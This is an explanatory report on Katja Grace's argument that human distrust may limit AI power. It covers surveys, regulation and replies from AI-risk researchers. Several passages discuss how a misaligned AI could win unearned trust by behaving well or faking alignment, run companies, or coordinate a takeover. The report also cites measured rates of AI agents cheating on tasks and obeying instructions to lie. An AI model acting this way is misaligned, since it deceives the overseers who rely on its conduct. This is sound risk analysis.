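# Katja Grace's trust argument: does human distrust limit the power of AI?

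## What does the trust argument claim?

Katja Grace argues that employers, governments and private users have reason to give work to a person with good software rather than to an AI system that acts on its own, unless the AI is much better. Her reason is that nobody can yet verify what such a system values or how it will behave. If enough of them choose the person, humans could keep the work, and the influence that comes with it, for longer than one would expect from the AI's skill alone. The argument takes up one paragraph of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It is the ninth of what AI Impacts (2022) described as sixteen weaknesses in the usual argument for AI risk.

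Grace co-founded AI Impacts with Paul Christiano in 2014 and leads its research on questions about AI's future that affect present decisions. Her survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, released in January 2024, was the largest of its kind, according to TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024).

### The case Grace was answering

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Grace opens her post by outlining the standard argument that AI poses such a risk. She calls it the basic case and assembled it from her reading and years of conversation with people who worry about AI. The argument has three steps, and in each one "superhuman" means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

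The first step is that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals. An AI agent here means a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. Agents are commercially valuable because users can give them an objective without working out how to achieve it. Training may also produce agents unintentionally, and some theorists argue that a system with weak goals will tend to develop stronger ones.

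The second step is that the goals will probably be bad, about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody has a usable description of human goals or knows how to reliably put a chosen goal into a system that learns from data. Dangerous goals are easy to find and can be profitable for a time. In Grace's example, an AI that aims only to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to harm society openly. A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers or users intend.

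In the third step, the agents with bad goals take control of the future from humans, which Grace says could happen in two ways. AI could destroy humanity quickly, using technology and schemes beyond human reach, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement. Or AI systems could build up power and resources over time because their greater intelligence wins them a larger share than people get. In this slow takeover, humans would lose control gradually, over years or decades. Grace included both routes when she summarized the case in an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter *Future Matters*.

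The trust argument applies mainly to a gradual takeover, which depends on many separate decisions to hire AI. For example, a company lets an agent run its purchasing, then its pricing, and its competitors do the same. Distrust can influence each of these decisions. The argument applies less to an AI that can invent a weapon and wipe out humanity, because it does not need anyone to hire it.

### The paragraph on trust

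Grace supposes that AI agents are only mildly more competent than humans using tool AI, meaning AI that does cognitive work on request while a person decides what to aim for. Even then, she writes, agents might out-compete people, "just more slowly". Her trust argument is that human distrust could hold the agents back further.

Grace argues that AI systems have a disadvantage "as employees of humans". She calls them "intrinsically untrustworthy" for as long as people do not understand them well enough to know their values or predict their behavior in a given case. That time limit fits poorly with the word "intrinsically", but it matters more. The problem is how little people know about the systems, so better knowledge could solve it.

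Grace splits the disadvantage into two costs. The first is that a slightly misaligned agent does the job less well, because it aims at something slightly different from what the user wants. The second is that an employer who can't tell whether an agent shares their values has to allow for the possibility that it will do something terrible. The employer has to average the expected harm over all the agents this one might turn out to be, so even a perfectly aligned system can lose the job to a person. If engineers learned to align AI but not to demonstrate that they had done so, the first cost would vanish and the second would remain. These two costs, plus the expense of checking the agent's work, make up what can be called the cost of distrust.

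Grace describes the argument as "only a further force" against AI supremacy and grants that the systems may be powerful enough to be worth the risk. In the world she sketches where the argument matters, agents are not hugely better than people with less agent-like software, and those people often get the job if trustworthiness matters for it. Trustworthiness hardly matters for a lot of work. For example, a user who can see at a glance whether a translation or a spreadsheet is right has little need to know the values of the system that made it.

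Grace writes about trustworthiness and verification. She doesn't discuss accountability, meaning whether there is someone to sue, fire or jail when the work goes wrong, so anyone who lists it among her reasons is adding to her argument. A vendor could provide accountability by insuring its agent and paying for every mistake, but the customer would know no more than before about what the agent was trying to do.

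She offers little evidence that people choose this way. Earlier in the post she remarks that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, but she calls this anecdotal and minor. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she similarly says that a company wants an employee to know the role, stick to it and leave the rest of the company alone. Both remarks are about human employees. Experiments and surveys would have to test whether people hold back from AI in the same way.

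### Why the advantage might be small

Everything so far depends on agents being only mildly better, a condition Grace draws from the two sections of her post just before the paragraph on trust.

The first of these is about where human power comes from. Grace thinks it comes from what people inherit from others and how well they can coordinate, rather than from individual intelligence. She is disagreeing with an argument often used to introduce AI risk, that humans rule over other animals because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would rule over humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may spend the whole day getting a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics brought from across the oceans. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, but he inherits the knowledge and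 wealth that countless others built up, and he can use banks and instant messaging to coordinate with strangers. Alice's best chance of doing that is an occasional meeting of several tribes.

If that is right, an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to do what only a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted scientist John von Neumann among them. Grace estimates that someone who expects a single, slightly superhuman mind to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. A mind like that could make substantial progress in one line of research. Its natural way to get ahead would be to sell its work to others, as humans do, and for that it would need an employer's trust.

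This supports the condition less than it first appears to. The examples of Alice and the Manhattan Project are good evidence that one AI system acting alone would have limited power, but they tell us fairly little about many systems working together. Grace allows that a set of systems that together outmatch a large number of people could make great progress, and her best guess is that AI would be better than humans at both absorbing human knowledge and coordinating. A large population of agents that pooled what they learned would have much of what makes Bob powerful.

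The second section gives a better reason. Grace points out that "human level" changes as humans get new tools, so an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the current ones. In her example, an agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use that year's image generators. If every new capability also reaches people as a tool, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead on important tasks.

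She then lists what an agent might still have over a person with tools:

- There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if training for the capability always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal and can fit every part of the work to it, while a tool that handles one part does not know what the part is for.
- A capability inside one's own mind is smoother to use than one outside it.

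Grace illustrates the last of these advantages by comparing someone who is quick at mental arithmetic with someone who has to fetch a calculator. The quick one will probably buy cheaper groceries. For a single large financial decision, the advantage disappears, because fetching the calculator takes very little effort compared with what is at stake. Grace concludes that agents might do best at rapid dealings with people and at fast-moving strategic contests, while people using tool AI do most of the large, one-off work such as advanced science. She says only that the first two advantages may or may not matter much, but knowing the goal should help in planning a long project so that all its parts serve one end.

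Grace conceded more in the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea. She said that a human with tools is probably less effective than an agent with the same capabilities built in, and doubted only that the agent's advantage is huge. Her 2022 claim was already limited. It was that a smaller gap means less pressure to hand power to AI, so humans lose control more slowly and other forces have a better chance of stopping the loss. Her examples of such forces are subsidies for human involvement and measures that put AI at a disadvantage in the economy. Distrust is another, and it doesn't require legislation. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 rewrite with Grace as its primary author, keeps the comparison with well-equipped humans but doesn't list trust as a separate objection.

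### What society lets an AI do

Banks and shops give Bob power only if he is allowed to use them. Grace notes that what a person can do varies enormously with whether they have a job, a salary, citizenship, an audience or even the presidency. She calls these permissions affordances. For an AI agent, they would include owning property, signing contracts, holding office and receiving pay, and humans may decide to grant few of them.

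People who sell their work can become powerful over time through their wages. An AI system does not need wages to motivate it and will probably have an owner, so the money goes to the owner and the system gains almost nothing from being good at its job. Grace sees one exception. An AI that writes advertisements might find wording that meets the client's brief and also nudges the world slightly toward the AI's own goals.

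Later in the post she imagines a world in which intelligence turns out not to be an overwhelming advantage. Many AI systems there pursue various goals. They own nothing, cannot vote, receive no pay and have almost no influence on anyone's decisions, and people generally treat them with suspicion, which on balance keeps them from gaining much power. The situation is precarious because the systems speak very persuasively and nobody can stop them from talking. There is a constant danger that people will willingly hand them power, moved by the claim that they are an oppressed minority who suffer. They are held back mainly because everyone understands their goals.

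A user who distrusts an agent turns it down for one job. A legal system that denies AI the right to own property has a broader effect, because it also binds users who trust AI. But Grace's imagined world needs both the rules and the distrust behind them, since people who came to trust the systems could change the rules.

### The argument as an inequality

Grace gives no formula and no figures. The inequality below is this report's own, and so are the numbers; they are there to show what the argument turns on. A user picks the agent over a person with tools if

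**G > d + qL + c**

Here *G* is the agent's advantage over the person when it behaves as it should, and *d* is the shortfall from slight misalignment. *q* is the probability the user assigns to the agent seriously betraying them, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of checking its work. Everything except *q* is in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars a year. Human employees steal and leak too, so *qL* is the expected loss beyond what a person in the same job would cause. The right-hand side is the cost of distrust.

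Suppose an agent has an advantage of 10 over a human, a shortfall of 2 and checking costs of 3, and the user thinks there is a 1% chance of a betrayal that would cost 2,000. The expected loss from betrayal is 20, which brings the total cost to 25. This exceeds the agent's advantage, so the human keeps the job. Removing the slight misalignment that causes the shortfall would lower the total only to 23. The agent would then do exactly what the user wants, but Grace's second cost would still rule it out, because the user cannot tell that it is aligned.

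A change in any one of three quantities gives the job to the agent.

| Case | *G* | *d* | *qL* | *c* | Total cost | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 1% × 2,000 = 20 | 3 | 25 | Human |
| Much abler agent | 50 | 2 | 1% × 2,000 = 20 | 3 | 25 | Agent |
| Less at stake | 10 | 2 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 3 | 6 | Agent |
| More trusting user | 10 | 2 | 0.1% × 2,000 = 2 | 3 | 7 | Agent |

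Grace concedes in her parenthesis that a much more capable agent is an exception. AI adoption usually starts with tasks where less is at stake. A user who still has all their doubts about an agent can sensibly let it book travel or sort invoices.

A more trusting user is the greater concern because, with the other starting numbers unchanged, the user chooses the AI agent once *q* falls below 0.25%. Nobody can measure the chance of betrayal that precisely in a system whose values they cannot inspect, so *q* is a belief based on impressions and can be wrong. Suppose the true chance is 1%, but a year of good service has persuaded the user that it is 0.1%. The user expects to gain 3 but would lose 15 on average. A misaligned agent that understood its position would have a strong reason to provide that year of good service. Elsewhere in the post, Grace describes such a system, which pretends during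 training to have the goals its makers want so that it can later pursue its own. Users can also overestimate the risk, and then they pay for a human or do without when a safe agent was available. Distrust protects people only to the extent that it matches the actual risk. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts in 2024, includes the hopeful suggestion that humans can keep track of which AI systems deserve trust.

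A user counts only their own losses in *L*. If a betrayal would make the user lose 100 and everybody else lose 1,900, the user sees a total cost of 6 and hires the agent, although the cost to society is the original 25. Grace likewise expects buyers to accept AI systems that are more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others.

### How worried Grace is

Grace says in the post that the gaps she lists may be fillable, that others may already have filled some, and that she had not yet reviewed the literature. In 2022 she thought enough of the uncertainties might turn out the dangerous way to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

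In the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Grace said her last estimate of the chance of the world being destroyed was about 19%, based on rough calculation and some guessing. She called this "still pretty bad" and thought her estimate might have risen since, partly because of how people behaved during the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually works out what would happen if people tried to make things go well, and the pandemic showed her how far that can be from what they actually do. Thinking about a pandemic in the abstract, she would have expected everyone to be wearing highly protective masks by the second day. Instead, many people would not wear a mask at all, and the better masks took perhaps years to catch on. The trust argument also assumes that people who have good reason to be careful will act on it.

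## Do people hold back from using AI they distrust?

People mostly keep using AI they distrust. They are more careful about letting it act unsupervised where a mistake could hurt someone. The trust argument predicts restraint in these situations because the possible loss is large. But in the clearest cases of restraint, governments imposed it, and there is much less evidence that employers or users hold back voluntarily.

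People's attitudes toward AI, their use of it and the power they give it can easily diverge. A programmer who asks an AI for code and reads every line before running it has used the AI without giving it any power. A programmer who lets the AI release code to customers unread has given it considerable power. Both would count as users in a survey of usage, and they may express equal doubt about AI in a survey of trust.

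### Distrust and use in the same people

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about both trust and use in its annual survey. The 2025 edition drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). Among respondents, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year before, and 47.1% used them every day. Over the same year, the share who no longer trusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

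Some developers must be using AI tools they distrust. Adding the weekly and monthly users from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* brings the share who used AI at all to 78.5%. Even if every non-user distrusted the tools' accuracy, they would account for only 21.5 points of the 46% who did. So at least 24% of respondents used tools whose accuracy they distrusted, assuming the same people answered both questions, and the real figure is probably much higher. But the respondents volunteered, and as Our World in Data (2026) notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, they may not represent developers worldwide.

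A broader survey supports the same conclusion. For the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least a fifth of the respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

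This is weaker evidence against Grace's argument than it may look. The developers doubted whether the code was correct, which they can check by testing it. Grace is concerned with what an agent is aiming at, which can't be determined by testing a single piece of code. A developer who expects bugs and looks for them is also putting effort into checking, as her argument predicts.

In the Melbourne study, Gillespie and colleagues also found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI. These findings fit poorly with Grace's argument. Skipping the check is sensible when little depends on the answer, but the mistakes suggest that people skip it more often than they should.

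### Companies that buy despite warnings

American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though businesses have security staff and more to lose than individuals. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on these companies. The chairs consider the models a security risk. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies adopt them because they are cheap, easily customized and effective.

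Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

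The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party see a precedent in Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two firms' equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

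How far this counts against the trust argument depends on whether the people using the models are the ones who distrust them. The committees distrust the models, but the engineers at Airbnb may not. As a precaution, Airbnb also runs the models on servers in the United States, which the committees agree substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. This would not catch a hidden flaw in how a model behaves, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such flaws. The companies still used the models, although this risk is close to Grace's problem of values that nobody can verify.

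However, the buyers were choosing between one AI and another, mostly for customer service, coding and stocktaking. Much of the harm that worries the committees would fall on the whole country, so the case is good evidence that buyers give little weight to a warning when others would suffer most of the harm. It is weaker evidence about whether they would prefer a person for a job where they could lose heavily.

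### Resistance to better and cheaper AI

Grace makes an exception for AI that is much better than people. *Performance or Principle* (2025), by the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley, measured how much of the public's resistance goes away in that case. In the study, 2,357 US adults gave 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was at the time, then for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and cost less.

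Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of the time and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. They opposed automating another 12% however good the AI was, because they found it morally repugnant. On a scale of repugnance from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and file clerks 2.17.

That leaves about 30% of occupations that respondents would not hand over even to the better AI, but don't treat as morally off limits. Distrust of the kind Grace describes may be part of the reason. The survey can't show whether it is, because Friis and Riley described an AI that does the job better and did not raise the possibility that it might secretly have a different goal. The same wording probably inflates the 58%, since someone who accepts an AI that is better by definition might still refuse a real one with a short record.

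Moral objection is likely to last longer than distrust. A parent who thinks it wrong for a machine to raise a child will still object after seeing proof that the machine is safe. But moral objection is a weak defense against AI gaining power, because it mostly protects jobs such as priest and childminder, which involve little control over money or armed force. Administrative law judges, at 5.62, are the main exception among the highest moral objection scores that Friis and Riley report. People who buy, sell, schedule and plan for large organizations would matter more in a slow takeover, and transportation planners scored only 2.38.

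### Users who want an obedient agent

The trust argument concerns employers who want honest work and fear not getting it, but some employers don't want honest work. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on people who could profit by cheating. In the simplest, participants privately watched ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

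| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated more when the instructions they gave were vaguer. With the dial, they could ask for profit without having to tell the machine to lie.

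The evidence is mixed on whether people seek out AI agents because they blur responsibility. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Köbis and colleagues expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more of them, but about half delegated with each interface. After two later studies, in which participants had both done the task and delegated it, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. That is a kind of restraint, but it concerns small, tedious tasks, and participants may have just liked being in control.

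When participants could pick an agent by its past reports, however, they preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. The machines were also more obedient. Human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such instructions in a tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The newest of those models was Llama 3.3, so the exact rates are out of date.

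An employer who wants something dishonest done can't rely on a human, who may refuse. This gives the employer a reason to prefer an AI system even if it is no better at the work, which counts against Grace's claim that AI systems have a disadvantage as employees.

### How regulators hand out authority

These experiments put nobody's health at risk, but since October 2026 Utah has let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions under a state pilot. Bruce (2026) described the pilot's three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm that a bad choice can do.

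Utah starts out distrusting the AI and trusts it more as its record grows. If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p* for each patient, the chance of *n* patients in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 100 patients without a serious error would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6%.

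That may be enough for acne cream, but it would be far too little for a drug that can kill. In the earlier worked example, the user hires the agent once the chance of betrayal falls below 0.25%. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,200 patients without an error. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not a physician will check.

Utah relies on predicting the AI's behavior in a very narrow task, which doesn't require anyone to know what the AI values. The state also hedges through the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (2026). The relief from state rules lasts twelve months and is not an endorsement, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under the laws the agreement leaves in force.

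Still, AI systems are gaining authority. Utah has approved three new health pilots that could ultimately provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In November the state posted a draft law that would classify clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the classes: assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, directive systems act first under an approved written protocol, and autonomous systems treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

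Waymo, a company with a much longer record, lost some of its authority on November 11, 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

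Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported that month, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The ban suggests that regulators care about more than this average, which doesn't predict what the cars will do at a closed lane. The department complained that the cars kept entering construction zones after the company had taken corrective action. A software mistake, unlike a human driver's, can also recur in every car that runs the software. The ban is good evidence for Grace's point that an AI loses work when it behaves unpredictably, even if it performs well overall.

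The freeway ban is weaker evidence that customers will hold back. It left city streets open, and Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week there, according to Fortune. Companies do sometimes block AI agents. The Record, a news site, reported that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would stop customers from using them. Like the freeway ban, this limits what an agent can do even for a customer who trusts it completely.

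### Whether the distrust is deserved

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, with figures on how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Some distrust is clearly deserved. Few employers would keep a person who cheated on one task in twelve, roughly the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks, if each task carried that risk independently. Rates in a safety test may differ from those in ordinary work, though, and cheating on a task is much less serious than the terrible act that Grace's employer fears. It is closer to the other problem she describes, the shortfall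 from slight misalignment.

The variation in cheating rates between models matters as much as the overall rate. Someone who distrusts "AI" in general, which is what most surveys ask about, will trust the best model too little and the worst far too much. Judging a model by its maker is also unreliable, since one of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Published rates help buyers judge better, but a buyer who learns that one agent cheats may switch to another agent. Grace's argument depends on some of those buyers going back to a person instead.

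### Whether the advantage is still mild

Grace's argument applies where agents are only mildly better than people with tools, and how much better they are varies by field. The obvious attraction of using AI to prescribe acne treatments is price, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. In software, Grace's condition no longer seems to hold if "tools" means the less agent-like programs she had in mind. Agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Staff at those companies know more than almost anyone about how the models misbehave, but they still delegate work to them. They can test much of the code, which makes it easier to check, and their companies face competition.

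But a programmer's best tool is now an agent, so the choice is increasingly between supervised and unsupervised agents. Suppose a task would take a programmer eight hours, and reviewing an agent's work on it would take two. Using the agent saves the programmer six hours, and dropping the review would save only two more. If a mistake could do serious damage, the review is worth keeping. So on a single task, distrust can lead people to keep supervising agents long after they have stopped doing the work themselves.

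Over an eight-hour day, though, one agent could finish eight such tasks, while the programmer could review only four. Ten agents could finish eighty, but the programmer could still review only four, so an employer who insisted on reviewing everything would have to leave most of the agents idle.

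## Could AI gain power without being trusted?

Those agents stay idle only while a human employer decides what they do. Several people who think AI risk is high doubt that employers will keep that control.

### Companies run by AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Grace on the forum LessWrong that the trust issue "stops applying" once AI systems can start their own companies. They would need to trust only each other, and they might be copies of the same system. Grace describes a disadvantage that AI systems have as employees, so an AI with no employer would not face it.

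Byrnes takes most of Grace's objections about AI's ability to overpower humanity as reasons to expect this to happen a bit later, rather than never. He argues that if people owe their power to working in groups, AI systems will eventually work in groups too, and because they can copy themselves, there could be trillions of them. Grace allows that AI systems without private fortunes, rights or positions of power might still take power in the long run if other aspects of the situation don't change.

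The best answer to Byrnes is that such a company would at first have to get its capital, legal standing and customers from humans. An AI employee can't save up to start one because, as Grace notes, the proceeds of its work go to its owner.

Customers may be the easiest to win over. Someone who buys a lamp needs it to work and has little reason to ask what the shop's manager values. An AI agent called Luna already manages Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Shoppers' distrust is unlikely to stop a business like this. Investors and lawmakers have more power to do so, and more reason to ask who is in charge.

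US law does not currently treat an AI system as a legal person, so it has no rights or duties of its own. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, and legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The bans have little immediate effect because AI already lacked these rights. They mainly stop judges from recognizing an AI as a person later.

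A newer bill in Missouri would bar AI from owning any property, including digital assets, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, according to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026). Another newer bill, in the Ohio General Assembly, would also bar AI systems from serving as officers or directors. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

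These measures limit what AI can do, but distrust of the kind Grace describes doesn't seem to be the main motive. Idaho's law came out of opposition to environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. The sponsor in Ohio argued that only humans bear God's image. In Oklahoma, the sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky legislator's bill has a similar aim, to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Laws with motives like these might survive even if people came to trust AI, but they are poor evidence that distrust will produce more of them.

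The bans have a large gap, because a corporation is already a legal person and, as AI Frontiers points out, the enacted laws don't address whether AI agents may run one. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may soon allow it. A draft law would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, managed by an AI agent in a test supervised by the state. Stan (2026) writes in *Delaware AIC* that the agent could direct the company to hold and sell property, take on obligations and sue. No legislator had introduced the draft by mid-November 2026, but Spotlight Delaware expected one to do so in 2027.

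It is unclear what existing law already allows AI agents to do. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, proposed the AIC together. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay which argued that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. But Patibanda-Sanchez has also told a state commission that an agent probably could not start a limited liability company, because Delaware's rules require various "human touches". She thought an agent could raise money or buy companies, Government Technology reported.

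Each of the proposed Delaware companies would have one human or corporate member. If the member is the owner, as in a limited liability company, the profits would still go to that member, as Grace expects. But the agent would decide how to use the company's money from day to day. A hired chief executive with no shares can close a factory or choose a supplier, and can become powerful without becoming rich. Grace's point about proceeds therefore answers the worry that AI will accumulate wealth better than it answers the worry that AI will accumulate control.

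Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued on safety grounds that advanced AI systems should perhaps have legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable, since an agent with assets has something to lose. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's most advanced systems would be disastrous, and they recommend keeping control with natural persons. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has mixed implications for the trust argument, because property might give an AI a reason to keep its promises, but it is also the capital that Byrnes's companies would need.

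Even without any change in the law, a willing human could lend an AI a bank account and a legal identity, as a participant in a LessWrong discussion pointed out. The AI would then have to trust that person, since it could hardly sue a partner who kept the money. But it would need only one reliable partner, so the law would have to deter everyone who might volunteer. Legal barriers will probably delay AI-controlled companies without preventing all of them. A few such companies would still be far from running an economy, and to grow they would need banks, landlords and suppliers, any of whom could refuse to deal with them.

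### Systems too capable to turn down

The researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in October 2022 without answering her objections about AI's power one by one. She had asked whether AI somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity. They thought the answer mattered little, because people would keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity.

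They argued that people will do so because some of the things people want are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes aims harder to achieve over time. If one party wins elections with an AI that places advertisements extremely well, the other party needs a better AI to beat it. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that people will mostly not build systems they know will lead to bad outcomes. But people might not notice outcomes getting worse, or alignment methods might work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

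In terms of the earlier inequality, they expect the agent's advantage, *G*, to keep growing. Grace's exception for much better agents already covers this, but the disease example adds the possibility that no human can do the job. If no human with tools can find a cure, a user who distrusts the agent goes without one.

However, a more capable agent can usually do more damage too. In the earlier table, the agent's advantage rose from 10 to 50 while the possible loss stayed at 2,000. If the loss also grew fivefold, to 10,000, a 1% chance of betrayal would cost 100 on average, and the human would keep the job. If the user bore only a twentieth of that loss, the agent would get the job, because the user's total cost would be 10. Growing capability therefore overcomes distrust most easily when people other than the user would suffer most of the harm.

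A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply raised a different objection. The commenter had no doubt that some AI system could take over the world as it was in 2022, but argued that the capability needed for a takeover will rise too, because people will get better at aligning and controlling AI and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. The commenter also asked why AI systems would not simply keep working for humans, who own most of the property.

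The commenter compared AI systems with soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful over the centuries. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no soldier today could take over even a small city alone. A coup requires a significant part of the army, and the plotters struggle to trust one another because everyone who joins is already breaking a promise.

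This is also a problem for Byrnes's companies, which depend on AI systems trusting each other. If people can't verify what an AI values, other AIs may not be able to either. The problem may be smaller for copies of the same AI. A coup would be much easier to organize in an army where every soldier was a copy of the same person, because each could guess what the others wanted and would do. The commenter agreed that copies have a lot in common, but thought that coordinating in secret would still be hard.

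One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well. The author still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and did not think anyone yet knew how to make AI systems supervise each other well enough. The author also thought that if AI's abilities grew very quickly, AI would be very unlikely to keep working within human society. The disagreement is largely about whether defenses can keep pace with AI, and neither side estimated how fast each would improve.

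### Trust that AI hasn't earned

A misaligned system might also gain power by behaving well until people had given it enough. Distrust would then fail to limit its power, even though no one had decided to take a risk.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described the difficulty in 2023 with an analogy that appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to find an adult to run it until he grows up. Many people apply because the company is worth so much. The boy has no adult allies, and he can't tell from interviews, work trials or references which applicants care about his interests and which are just good at seeming reasonable.

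All the applicants in this story are human, so humans can be hard to read too. The boy is in trouble because he understands much less than they do and needs a manager. An employer who can still give the work to a person with good tools is better off. Adults have long experience of judging other adults, and can check one applicant's story against another's. Cotra's analogy fits best when AI is so far ahead that no human can do the job, which is also when Grace expects distrust to matter least.

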